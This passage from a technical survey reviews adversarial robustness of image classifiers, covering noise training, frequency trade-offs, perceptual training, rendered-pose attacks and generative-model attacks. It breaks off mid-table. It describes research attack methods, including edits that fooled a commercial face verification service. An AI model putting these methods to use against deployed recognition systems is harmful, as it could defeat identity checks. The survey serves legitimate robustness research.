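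Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, each network against one of the eight attacks at one of several budgets, and tested them all against all eight attacks. The table shows the results for L∞ and L2 training, with budgets based on pixel values from 0 to 255. An L2 budget of 2,400 is about 9.4 when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Training noise and budget | Clean accuracy (%) | L∞ score | L2 score | ImageNet-UA score |
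|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞, 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| L∞, 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L∞, 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L∞, 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L∞, 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, 600 | 84.7 | 61.9 | 71.6 | 40.0 |
| L2, 1,200 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| L2, 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L2, 4,800 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

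Training against even very mild additive noise helps protect against other perturbations. Training with an L∞ budget of a single step raised the ImageNet-UA score from 14.0 to 30.7 and lowered clean accuracy by half a point.

At larger L∞ budgets, a higher L∞ score no longer means a higher ImageNet-UA score. The ImageNet-UA score peaks at 42.3 and falls to 31.8 at the largest budget, although the L∞ score there is 88.1. A developer choosing by L∞ score would pick the budget of 16 and lose almost five points on the unforeseen attacks. Kang and colleagues conclude that these networks fit L∞ noise in a way that reduces generalisation. The L2 score also falls, from 73.6 to 41.9, so the problem extends to additive perturbations.

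L2 training reached a score of 50.7, and Kang and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for later work. It outperforms L∞ training only at larger budgets. L∞ training's best score is 42.3, at a clean accuracy of 83.9%, and interpolating between the L2 networks with budgets of 600 and 1,200 gives the same score at that accuracy. As the budget grows further, L2 training keeps improving for a while, but the networks make more errors on clean images.

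The ImageNet-UA score includes L1 noise, so part of the gain from L2 training comes from resisting another form of additive noise. The published averages show that L1 and JPEG together can't account for the whole gain. The L2-trained network averages 50.7 over six attacks, a total of 304. Even if it had scored 100 on both L1 and JPEG, it would average 26 on Elastic, Fog, Snow and Gabor. An ordinary network totals 84 over all six, so it could average at most 21 on those four. Kang and colleagues report substantial gains on Elastic, Snow and Gabor, but not on Fog.

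Transferred protection is still much weaker than protection from training directly against an attack, which usually gives scores above 80 and often above 90. Training against several attacks together did not close the gap. Kang and colleagues attacked each training image with both L∞ and L2 noise and trained on whichever version had the higher loss. This doubled the computation and raised the best ImageNet-UA score from 50.7 to 50.9. Combining L∞ noise with warps was harmful. A network trained only against strong Elastic warps scored 91 under that attack, while one trained jointly on the same warps and L∞ noise scored 43.

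### Transfer in the 2023 revision

In 2023, Kaufmann and colleagues replaced the score with plain accuracy, averaged over eight core attacks at medium strength. Their numbers are lower than the earlier scores and not comparable with them, because the researchers used all 1,000 ImageNet classes and did not divide by the results of direct training. An ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 1.6%. L∞ training raised this to 10.0% and L2 training to 13.9%.

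The table gives the accuracy under each attack, in per cent. The last column is for a vision transformer, ViT-base.

| Attack | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, L∞ 8/255 | ResNet-50, L2 budget 5 | ViT-base, L∞ 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 54.5 | 56.1 | 76.8 |
| JPEG | 0.0 | 6.9 | 39.7 | 52.6 |
| Elastic | 4.4 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 26.3 |
| Wood | 6.3 | 23.9 | 19.4 | 47.2 |
| Glitch | 0.4 | 14.4 | 12.2 | 13.8 |
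| Kaleidoscope | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 8.1 |
| Pixel | 0.3 | 5.2 | 9.7 | 11.9 |
| Snow | 0.1 | 15.6 | 15.4 | 27.1 |
| Gabor | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 19.5 |
| Average of eight attacks | 1.6 | 10.0 | 13.9 | 25.8 |

Kaufmann and colleagues take these averages as evidence that L2 training generalises better than L∞ training. But almost all of the difference between the two ResNet-50 networks comes from JPEG, the attack most like additive noise. Without JPEG, both kinds of training help by about the same modest amount, with averages of 10.4% for L∞ and 10.2% for L2, compared with 1.8% for the ordinary network. Both barely help ResNet-50 against Kaleidoscope or Gabor, and they lower clean accuracy by 20 points or more.

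The choice of network matters more than the choice of norm. At the same L∞ budget of 4/255, ResNet-50 averaged 7.9%, ConvNeXt-base (a modern convolutional network) 22.3% and ViT-base 25.8%. Not all of the gain from ConvNeXt and ViT comes from noise training, since an ordinary ConvNeXt of the same size (89 million parameters) averaged 9.7%. That network could have averaged at most 11.1% on the seven attacks other than JPEG, even if it scored zero under JPEG. The noise-trained ConvNeXt averaged 20.0% on those seven, so the protection also transfers in larger networks.

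A network can resist other attacks to some degree without resisting additive noise. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a bigger network without adversarial training, had an accuracy of 0.0% under L∞ noise at 4/255. It still did better than the noise-trained ConvNeXt-base on Elastic, Glitch, Kaleidoscope, Pixel and Gabor, and averaged 19.2% overall. A network's rank under L∞ noise can therefore be a poor guide to its rank under other attacks. The comparison doesn't show that noise training harms resistance to those five attacks, because the two networks also differ in size and pretraining. The figures for ordinarily trained networks may also be too high, because a weak search inflated the DINOv2 model's score in the same benchmark.

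On CIFAR-10, combining noise training with augmentation worked better than either alone. PixMix, which blends training images with other complex pictures, averaged 15.0% accuracy under the attacks, L∞ training at 4/255 averaged 37.3%, and the two together averaged 45.1%. The combination also had slightly better clean accuracy than L∞ training alone. Kaufmann and colleagues report that a method that learns to generate several types of training noise reached 51.1%, compared with 21.4% for the best norm-based baseline. That baseline is puzzling because they list 45.8% elsewhere for L2 training on the same data set, which would reduce the gain to about five points.

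Augmentation alone helped ResNet-50 much less on ImageNet. DeepAugment combined with AugMix averaged 1.8%, barely above ordinary training. AugMix had added ten points to the earlier score, but that score covers six sizes of each attack, including very mild ones, so augmentation may help most against weak attacks.

### Why random and adversarial noise go together

Training against adversarial noise also protects a network from random noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, explain this with the geometry of a linear classifier. If the classifier misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, then the L2 distance from the image to the nearest error is

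d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.23 away. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries, so a typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, away. The nearest error is more than 20 times closer than the random noise that reveals its existence.

Ford and colleagues found that several neural networks, although not linear, closely followed the relation that linear models have between the distance to the nearest error and the error rate in random noise. Their adversarial perturbations were therefore about as small as one would expect from their error rates in random noise. Increasing the distance to the nearest error should also make errors in random noise rarer, and both adversarial training and training on Gaussian noise increased the distance and lowered the error rate.

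Ford and colleagues inferred that work on adversarial robustness should be done together with work on more general corruptions. The formula supports this only for Gaussian noise, which spreads evenly in every direction around the image. Fog and contrast changes move an image far in particular directions that depend on its content, and training on noise can make a network less robust to these changes.

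### Frequencies, fog and contrast

Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, looked for the reason in the frequencies of an image. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the image and form its broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves form the fine detail. Natural images have most of their energy in the low frequencies, as do fog and contrast changes. Gaussian noise has equal energy at all frequencies, so a larger share of its energy is in fine detail.

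According to this explanation, training with noise teaches a network to ignore fine detail and rely on broad patterns. This makes it more robust to corruptions that disturb the detail but less robust to those that disturb the broad patterns.

Yin and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network normally, one with random Gaussian noise, one adversarially, and one with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations. They removed the brightness and contrast operations from AutoAugment because the test includes them. Each figure below is a percentage accuracy averaged over five severities of a randomly drawn corruption.

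| Corruption | Ordinary | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 76.2 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 85.3 | 70.7 |
| JPEG compression | 80.1 | 90.8 | 85.4 | 81.4 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 77.2 | 80.5 | 84.9 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 92.4 | 87.1 | 96.4 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 94.6 |
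| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 95.3 |

Noise training helps against several perturbations other than noise, such as glass blur and pixelation, but greatly reduces accuracy under fog. The adversarially trained network is nine points less accurate than the ordinary network on clean images. It loses 10 points under contrast changes, while the ordinary network loses 14, so its lower accuracy under those changes can be attributed to its errors on clean images. Under fog, it loses 15 points and the ordinary network loses only 6, so its lower clean accuracy does not fully explain the gap. Clean accuracy also cannot explain the losses of the network trained on Gaussian noise, which are 37 points under contrast changes and 22 under fog.

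The same trade-off appears on ImageNet. Training a ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise raised its accuracy under that noise from 44.9% to 69.6%, but lowered its accuracy under fog from 57.2% to 47.4% and under contrast changes from 44.5% to 35.8%. Accuracy on clean images fell by only two points.

Whether adversarial training makes the CIFAR-10 network more robust overall depends on the metric. Its average accuracy under all the corruptions is 81.0%, better than the ordinary network's 77.3%. But its mean corruption error, which averages the ratio of its error to the ordinary network's on each corruption, is 108%, worse than the ordinary network's 100%. The ordinary network makes few errors under brightness changes, so a rise from 5% to 13% there more than doubles the ratio and outweighs larger absolute gains under noise.

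Yin and colleagues tested the frequency explanation more directly by adding single waves to images. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network was very sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Both kinds of noise training made the network much more robust to high-frequency waves and somewhat less robust to the lowest ones. When random noise contained only a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either noise-trained network.

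They also filtered the network's inputs. On CIFAR-10, removing high frequencies lowered accuracy under fog from 90.0% to 81.9%, much as noise training does, but raised it under most kinds of blur. On ImageNet, removing the lowest frequencies raised accuracy under fog from 57.2% to 64.6% and lowered it under Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 39.8%. These experiments change only the frequencies available to the network, so they are good evidence that reliance on low frequencies contributes to the trade-off. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* describes the same pattern in a 2023 review of earlier work and cites Tsuzuku and Sato for similar results.

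### Noise that imitates fog

Frequency alone does not explain whether training on additive noise protects against other perturbations. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on additive noise in which each wave had the same typical strength as in the fog corruption. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in fog fell at every severity, from 96.1% to 90.9% in the mildest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the heaviest.

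Additive noise is a poor substitute for fog here, even when its frequencies match. Yin and colleagues suspect this is because a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies, where natural images have little energy, but ignoring low frequencies means discarding much of the picture. It may also matter that the noise matches only the average strength of each wave in the fog. It does not match the way the waves line up to form a bank of fog, or the loss of contrast in the objects behind it.

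Training on one type of noise may not help even with another type of noise. Yin and colleagues cite *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Temme and colleagues, 2018) to support the claim that training on some corruptions often transfers badly to others. But training on Gaussian noise improved their own network from 54.3% to 83.1% under impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values.

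A more varied training set can avoid the trade-off. AutoAugment improved accuracy under both fog and contrast changes, and its average accuracy over all the corruptions, 86.1%, was the highest of the four networks. Yin and colleagues also trained on every available corruption except the one being tested. Accuracy under fog was 90.6%, close to the ordinary network's 90.0%, and accuracy under contrast changes rose from 82.3% to 90.2%. However, these tests draw corruptions at random. Augmentation helped only slightly against the 2023 attacks, which suggests that variety alone is a weak defence against attacks that search for harmful perturbations.

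### Training within a learned image distance

The training method in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, by Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, searches for harmful changes within a limit on the learned distance LPIPS, so it can cover some warps and colour changes as well as noise. This version of LPIPS has no weights fitted to human judgements, and the computer calculates it in four steps:

1. Run both images through a network and record the activations in every layer.
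2. At each position in a layer, scale the activations to a Euclidean length of 1.
3. Divide each layer by the square root of its number of positions, so that large layers do not dominate, and join all the layers into one list, φ(x).
4. Take the Euclidean distance between the lists, d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖.

The activations can come from a separate network, such as AlexNet, or from the classifier itself. If they come from the classifier, the meaning of the distance changes during training.

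Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi checked the distance against human vision by collecting about 14,000 judgements of whether two briefly shown images were the same or different. The pairs came from seven attacks, each at three strengths. When the distance was computed from AlexNet's activations, its average for an attack correlated at 0.94 with the share of "different" answers. This supports using the distance to compare how visible these attacks are, which is a narrower question than whether an altered image keeps its label.

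Perceptual adversarial training minimises the usual worst-case loss, but over images within a distance ε of the original:

average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε of L(θ, x′, y) ].

It is hard to project an image back inside this limit, so the search instead subtracts a penalty from the loss,

λ × max(0, d(x, x′) − ε),

which is zero within the limit and grows outside it. The fast version for training skips the final projection, so some training images may lie slightly beyond ε.

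Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi tested ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, at budgets where people found the perturbations about equally visible. The table gives accuracies in per cent, and the last column gives the percentage of images that a network classified correctly under all five attacks.

| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | Warp | Recolouring | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
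| Ordinary | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| L∞ noise | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 |
| L2 noise | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 |
| Recolouring | 90.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.0 |
| Perceptual, AlexNet | 75.7 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 55.9 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 25.5 |
| Perceptual, own activations | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 |

Of the five attacks, only recolouring is neither a warp nor close to additive noise. A network trained on L∞ noise classified 37.5% of recoloured images correctly, over half the accuracy of a network trained on recolouring, but the network trained on recolouring had almost no resistance to noise.

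Perceptual training with AlexNet can be compared fairly with training on L2 noise because their clean accuracies are almost equal. Their results under noise and JPEG are also nearly identical, but perceptual training scores 16 points higher under warps and 10 points higher under recolouring, where training on L2 noise protects least. On CIFAR-10, the version of perceptual training that used the network's own activations reached 71.0% under recolouring, compared with 65.0% for a network trained on recolouring.

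Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi explain the gain by noting that attacks people notice equally often can have very different L2 or L∞ norms, so a norm limit large enough to cover them all would be too large for training. The learned distance gives these attacks similar values, so one moderate limit covers most of them.

Perceptual training lowered clean accuracy by 13 to 17 points. A stronger search within the same kind of distance reduced the best network's accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes to 2.4%, so perceptual training does not make networks robust to the whole family of perturbations it trains on. The five main attacks also include no weather or overlaid patterns. When Kaufmann and colleagues tested perceptual training on their eight core attacks, again with 100 classes, it averaged 26.2% accuracy, compared with 22.6% for the best norm-based training. Adding a penalty on variation in the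 network's higher-level features raised perceptual training's average to 29.5%.

### A penalty in place of a fixed budget

Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, argue that the learned distance is not the main reason for the gain. They credit the penalty. Their search returns to additive noise and looks for the δ that maximises

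L(θ, x + δ, y) − λ‖δ‖₂,

with no fixed limit on the norm. An image that the network classifies confidently receives a large perturbation, because the loss can rise a long way before the penalty outweighs it. An image that the network already gets badly wrong receives almost none. Ordinary projected gradient descent gives both images perturbations of about the same size.

They also object that LPIPS is biased, unlike the L2 norm, which treats all pixels alike. A classifier's inner layers respond mainly to the object in the foreground, so changes to the background add little to the LPIPS distance, and the search can concentrate its changes there.

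Azizmalayeri and Rohban tuned the competing methods to similar clean accuracy. They report that their own method's average accuracy under unseen attacks was 5.9 points higher than the best competitor's on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 points higher on the 100 ImageNet classes. If these gains hold up, noise training transfers poorly partly because its budget is fixed, not because it uses noise.

Their theoretical argument covers fewer cases than the experiments. They bound the loss under an unseen attack by the loss under L2 noise of the same size, then assume that this size is close to that of the training noise. This assumption is reasonable for a faint pattern or a slight warp. But darkening a photograph by 30% can produce a change with an L2 norm of about 58, several times the largest L2 budget that Kang and colleagues used in the training runs above. The argument gives no useful bound for a change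 that large.

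## Tests with rendered scenes and images edited by generative models

Fog, recolouring and compression are applied to a finished image, but turning the object, moving the light or changing the object's material requires a model of the scene. A 3D renderer, the software used for computer games and animated films, gives exact control over pose, light, material and background, but its images look somewhat artificial. A generative model, a network trained on photographs to produce new images, can give more realistic results. It offers less control, because an instruction to change a person's hair may also change the face.

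### Why a turned object is not a warped image

A renderer computes an image R(φ) from a list of scene parameters φ, such as the shape, surface, position and orientation of each object, the lights, the background and the camera. To perturb the image, the tester changes some entries of φ and renders the scene again, instead of editing the pixels directly.

This matters most when an object turns in depth, because a warp can only rearrange what the camera recorded, and turning reveals surfaces that the original image does not contain. For example, if a bus 12 metres long and 2.5 metres wide is seen exactly from the front and then turns by 10 degrees, its side takes up about 12 × sin 10°, or 2.1 metres, of the visible width, and its front about 2.5 metres (ignoring perspective). Nearly half of the visible width is then a surface that the original image did not show.

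No function of the original image can supply the parts of an object that come into view when it is turned. For example, two buses with identical fronts but different advertisements on their sides look the same in the original image and different after they are turned. Knowing the depth of every pixel, which is enough to add realistic fog, would not help because it describes only the surfaces facing the camera.

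### Thirty objects in random poses

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested how well Google's Inception-v3 classifier recognises objects in unusual poses. They bought about a hundred 3D models and kept the 30 best, including a school bus, a park bench and a traffic light. They defined each pose by three angles (yaw, pitch and roll) and three position coordinates. They sampled the angles uniformly from the full circle and the position uniformly from the region that kept the object's centre in view. The background was a plain colour, so the network had to rely on the object itself.

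The median accuracy over the 30 objects was 3.09%. In ordinary upright views from twelve directions, the network recognised 83.2% of the renders, more than the 77.5% it achieved on ImageNet photographs. The comparison with photographs slightly favours the renders, because Alcorn and colleagues had selected 3D models that the network recognised.

The 3.09% figure depends heavily on how poses were sampled. Drawing angles uniformly gives many upside-down and steeply tilted views, which are rare on a road. The distance also varied widely. In a second renderer, which Alcorn and colleagues set up to match the first, the object was between 2 and 30 units from the camera, so its apparent width varied fifteenfold. Correct answers were concentrated at short distances, so some of the errors may come from distant objects that appeared small. Alcorn and colleagues write that people can recognise many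 of the misclassified poses, but this does not establish in what share of the whole pose space a person could name the object.

A second experiment measured sensitivity to smaller changes. It started with 100 poses of each object that the network had classified correctly and replaced one parameter at a time with 100 random values. The table gives medians.

| Parameter | New values that caused an error | Smallest change that caused an error |
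|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance from the camera | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.3° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.0° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.2° |

Horizontal and vertical shifts, which come closest to sliding the picture, caused the fewest errors. But the smallest changes that caused errors may exaggerate the network's sensitivity on ordinary photographs, because the starting poses came from the few random poses that the network got right, and many of these may already have been close to an error.

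Alcorn and colleagues also rendered the objects under bright, medium and dark light. For a typical object, accuracy differed by at most 2.29 percentage points between these settings, and they concluded that the network was vulnerable to unusual poses in any light. That is correct, but accuracy was near 3%, so it could hardly fall further. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how lighting affects accuracy on objects in recognisable poses.

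### Searching over six pose parameters

An ordinary renderer gives no useful gradient, for much the same reason as the edge of a black rectangle: the surface in front at a given pixel changes abruptly as the object moves. Alcorn and colleagues tried a differentiable renderer that smooths over these jumps, and they also estimated gradients by finite differences. For each parameter w, they rendered the scene at slightly higher and slightly lower values and computed

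[ L(w + h/2) − L(w − h/2) ] / h,

where L is the loss and h is 0.001. They described each angle by its cosine and sine, which gave nine parameters, so each step needed 18 renders and a run of 100 steps needed 1,800.

The goal was to make the network give a particular wrong answer. For each object, the targets were the 50 most common errors under random poses. Finite differences reached the target in 92% of trials, random search in 78%, and the differentiable renderer in 32%. The renderer did worse because its gradients were noisy, although its set-up differed slightly from the others.

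Random search works much better as a substitute for gradients here than it did for snow or JPEG compression, as expected with six parameters instead of thousands.

AlexNet also misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 had confidently got wrong, and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%. AlexNet's rate is weak evidence of a shared weakness, because it also misclassified 99.67% of random poses. The results for YOLOv3, an object detector trained on different photographs, are better evidence. It correctly labelled 81.0% of the poses that Inception-v3 had confidently recognised, but only 24.5% of those that Inception-v3 had got wrong.

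Training on unusual poses helped AlexNet recognize the objects in the training set but hardly helped with others. Its error rate on random poses of the 30 training objects fell to 6.7%, but it was still 89.2% on seven other objects from the same classes. The network seems to have learned how those particular objects look from every side rather than how a bus or a bench looks in general.

### Backgrounds, textures and the contents of a mug

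*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) extended this approach to other properties of a scene, using a software library of the same name that runs on the renderer Blender. The user supplies objects and environments, then chooses which properties may vary and how to explore the combinations. Blender is not differentiable, and Leclerc and colleagues describe their tests as mainly average-case. They tested a ResNet-18, which classifies 69.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly, on 3D models from 16 classes.

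Leclerc and colleagues varied the background by placing the objects in panoramic photographs of real places. Average accuracy on a grey pier was a fifth of that in a factory yard. They then rendered a coffee mug in all 408 panoramas. The network did best with skies, fields and mountains and worst with indoor and city scenes, although mugs are usually indoors. They suspected that clutter was the cause, and found that accuracy on the mug fell as the number of edges in the background rose. However, each panorama also lights the object, so some of the difference may come from the lighting.

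To test texture, Leclerc and colleagues covered household objects with the skins of seven animals, such as zebra and crocodile. Among renders that the network had classified correctly, the new texture reduced accuracy by 90 to 95%, and the predictions usually matched the skin rather than the shape. The pitcher was an exception, as the network most often classified it as a vase. They suggest that vases in the training photographs vary so much in texture that the network had to learn their shape.

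They also filled the mug with mixtures of water, milk and coffee. For a fixed viewpoint, the prediction stayed the same across all mixtures in only 20.7% of cases. Coffee favoured the answer "coffee mug", water shifted answers towards "bucket", and milk shifted them towards "cup" or "pill bottle". The network therefore uses the contents as a clue, but not every changed answer is a mistake, since a person might well call a mug of milk a cup.

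Another problem with the mug experiments is that the network recognised the mug poorly even in an easy pose on a white background. Its accuracy there was only 13.4%, compared with 42.0% for the mugs in ImageNet's validation photographs.

### Checking renders against photographs

A network might fail on a render because the image looks artificial, in which case it would do better on a photograph of the same scene. Both groups checked for this.

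Alcorn and colleagues paired 56 photographs with renders of the same object in the same pose and on the same background. The network's top prediction was the same for both images in 40 pairs (71.4%). They also collected 150 photographs from the internet that Inception-v3 misclassified and rendered each object in the same pose. The network also misclassified 98.3% of the renders based on photographs of unusual poses.

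That last figure adds little, because the network misclassified about 97% of random poses anyway. The photographs are better evidence, since they show that real objects in strange poses cause errors. Alcorn and colleagues found more examples by filming a phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella from odd angles. Where a misclassified photograph looked ordinary, the network recognised about 45% of the renders, so those renders were easier for it than the photographs.

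For a more demanding check, Leclerc and colleagues obtained a 3D model of a real studio room and, for each of several objects, selected five renders that the network classified correctly and five that it misclassified. They then rebuilt each scene in the room, using a phone app to match the position, and photographed it. In 85% of cases, the network was either right on both the render and the photograph or wrong on both. Since half of the chosen renders were classified correctly, this agreement would have been about 50% if the network's results on the photographs were unrelated to its results on the renders. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as the hammer and the drill, which suggests that some of the mismatch comes from how the renderer handles reflections.

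### Searching a generator's latent space

With a generative model, researchers don't need to build objects by hand. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) uses a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Its generator turns a list of random numbers z, called a latent code, and a class label y into an image g(z, y). During training, a second network learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, and the generator learns to fool it. This version also trains an auxiliary classifier to recognise each image's class.

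They define an unrestricted adversarial example as any image that a person can label and that the network labels differently. It doesn't have to be close to an existing photograph. To make a 3 that a network reads as an 8, their attack works as follows:

1. Draw a random code z⁰, which the generator would turn into an ordinary 3.
2. Starting from z⁰, use gradients to find a code z that lowers the sum

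−log f(8 | g(z, 3)) + λ₁ × average over i of [ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) ] − λ₂ log c(3 | g(z, 3)).

3. Decode z into an image and ask five people to label it, taking the majority vote.

Here f(8 | ·) is the attacked network's confidence in 8, and c(3 | ·) is the auxiliary classifier's confidence in 3. The middle term keeps the code near its starting point, so different starting points give different images. In a variant of the attack, any wrong label counts as a success, not just 8.

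Song and colleagues used that variant against two handwritten-digit networks certified against additive noise of up to 0.1 in L∞. The certificates guarantee that noise within this budget succeeds on at most 35.0% of images for one network and 5.8% for the other. The latent search had success rates of 86.6% and 88.8%, respectively, which is consistent with the certificates because its images lie outside the noise budget.

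The comparison shows how narrow the certificates are, but not that latent search is inherently stronger than noise. When Song and colleagues raised the noise budget to 0.31, additive noise succeeded against the first network on 86.0% of images, almost the same rate as latent search.

Song and colleagues kept only images that the network misclassified, so their success rates are the share of these images in which people saw the intended digit. For the digit 1, this share was only 48.3% for the first network and 57.3% for the second. The other images were no longer clear 1s. The labelling procedure was reliable, giving the right answer for 99.6% of real digits.

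The generator also stays fixed during the attack, which limits what the search can find. According to *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019), standard adversarial training quickly defends against the latent search, because the classifier learns to correctly classify the images this generator can make. An attack that keeps training the generator against the classifier got past the same defence.

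### Editing one attribute of a face

An attacker can also start from a real photograph and edit one feature. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (*SemanticAdv*, 2019) attacked face verification networks, which decide whether two photographs show the same person by measuring the distance between their embeddings. They used StarGAN, a generator that changes attributes such as hair colour or expression, and chose 17 attributes that should not affect a person's identity. They tried to make the network mistake the edited face for a particular other person.

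The generator first converts an image into a feature map, a grid of internal values, and then decodes this into a picture. Qiu and colleagues computed one feature map for the original attributes and another for the edited ones, and blended them:

f* = β ⊙ f_original + (1 − β) ⊙ f_edited,

where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication and each entry of β lies between 0 and 1. The search adjusts β, with a penalty on differences between neighbouring entries.

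If β were a single number, the result would be a partial edit, such as half-blonde hair. Because β has a separate weight for every entry of the feature map, the search has far more freedom and may produce patterns that no change of hair colour would. Qiu and colleagues found this version more effective than blending the attributes themselves. Some of its success may therefore come from the extra parameters rather than the attribute.

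The edited faces fooled a commercial verification service in 67.7% of cases, although the attack had never queried the service. Qiu and colleagues also report that defences designed for pixel noise worked less well against their edits than against noise. They used another generator to insert an object such as a car into street scenes, which could make a segmentation network (one that labels every pixel) miss a pedestrian.

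### A diffusion-based attack, step by step

Recent attacks mostly use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps until an image appears. Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, use one to create new pictures of a particular object, such as one corgi, in different poses and surroundings. Their test has six steps:

1. Take five or six photographs of the object.
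2. Fine-tune the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion XL on them, and generate 30 more pictures from prompts written by the language model GPT-4o.
3. Fine-tune a second diffusion model on the enlarged set. It now represents a probability distribution over pictures of this object, p_dis(x).
4. Choose a wrong class as the target, and define p_vic(x), which is high for images that the attacked network assigns to that class.
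5. Draw ten images from the distribution proportional to p_vic(x) × p_dis(x), which favours images that both show the object and fool the network.
6. Keep the image for which the target class ranks highest. Break ties by choosing either the highest or the lowest confidence in the target.

They attacked a ResNet-50 with every pairing of 26 objects and 30 target classes, for a total of 780 attacks. They then tested the resulting images on eight other networks, three of which were adversarially trained. The table compares the high-confidence version with the same method applied to a single photograph of each object, and with DiffAttack, an earlier diffusion-based attack. An attack succeeds on ResNet-50 if the target class is the network's top prediction, and on the other networks if it is among the top five. All figures are percentages.

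| Network | Whole concept | Single photograph | DiffAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (attacked) | 97.8 | 59.2 | 84.2 |
| VGG19 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 8.7 | 3.3 | 8.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 11.5 | 4.0 | 7.4 |
| Inception V3 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Inception V3, adversarially trained | 3.7 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| EfficientNet-B7, adversarially trained | 6.4 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
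| Ensemble IncRes V2, adversarially trained | 5.0 | 1.9 | 2.7 |

The attack almost always works on the network it was built for, but it seldom produces the same error on other networks. A random guess would put the target in the top five of 1,000 classes 0.5% of the time, so the transfer is real but small. The strongest colour-based attack in the comparison succeeded in only 1.2% of cases against ResNet-50 itself. Colour attacks had strong results in earlier tests, but those tests accepted any wrong answer rather than a specific one.

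Choosing the best of ten draws accounts for part of the high success rate. If each draw succeeded independently with a probability of 32%, at least one of ten would succeed 97.8% of the time. The single-photograph version also used ten draws, and its corresponding per-draw probability is about 9%. These are rough estimates because objects and targets differ in difficulty, but they suggest that the advantage of using the whole concept is larger than it appears from the final rates.

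Diffusion models can also produce a fixed test set. For *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) generated images of familiar objects with unusual backgrounds, textures and materials. They kept those that several networks misclassified, had people check the labels, and reported accuracy losses of up to 60% for models including CLIP. Because they selected for errors, accuracy on this set can't be used to estimate how often a new background or material causes a mistake.

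### Latent noise and flipped concepts

*Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether concept bottleneck models are more robust than standard classifiers, and compares two ways of changing a generated image. A concept bottleneck model first predicts attributes that people can understand, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and uses only these to choose a label. The study compares one with a standard classifier built on the same ResNet-50.

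Their "geometric" perturbations are random noise of limited L2 norm in the generator's latent code, not rotations or warps of the image. Their "semantic" perturbations switch a random selection of concepts on or off inside the generator before it produces the image. The table shows how often the predicted label changed. CUB contains 200 bird species, and RIVAL-10 has ten broad classes of animals and vehicles.

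| Perturbation | Concepts changed, CUB | Standard, CUB (%) | Bottleneck, CUB (%) | Standard, RIVAL-10 (%) | Bottleneck, RIVAL-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent noise, 0.1 | 0.79 | 42.2 | 46.6 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
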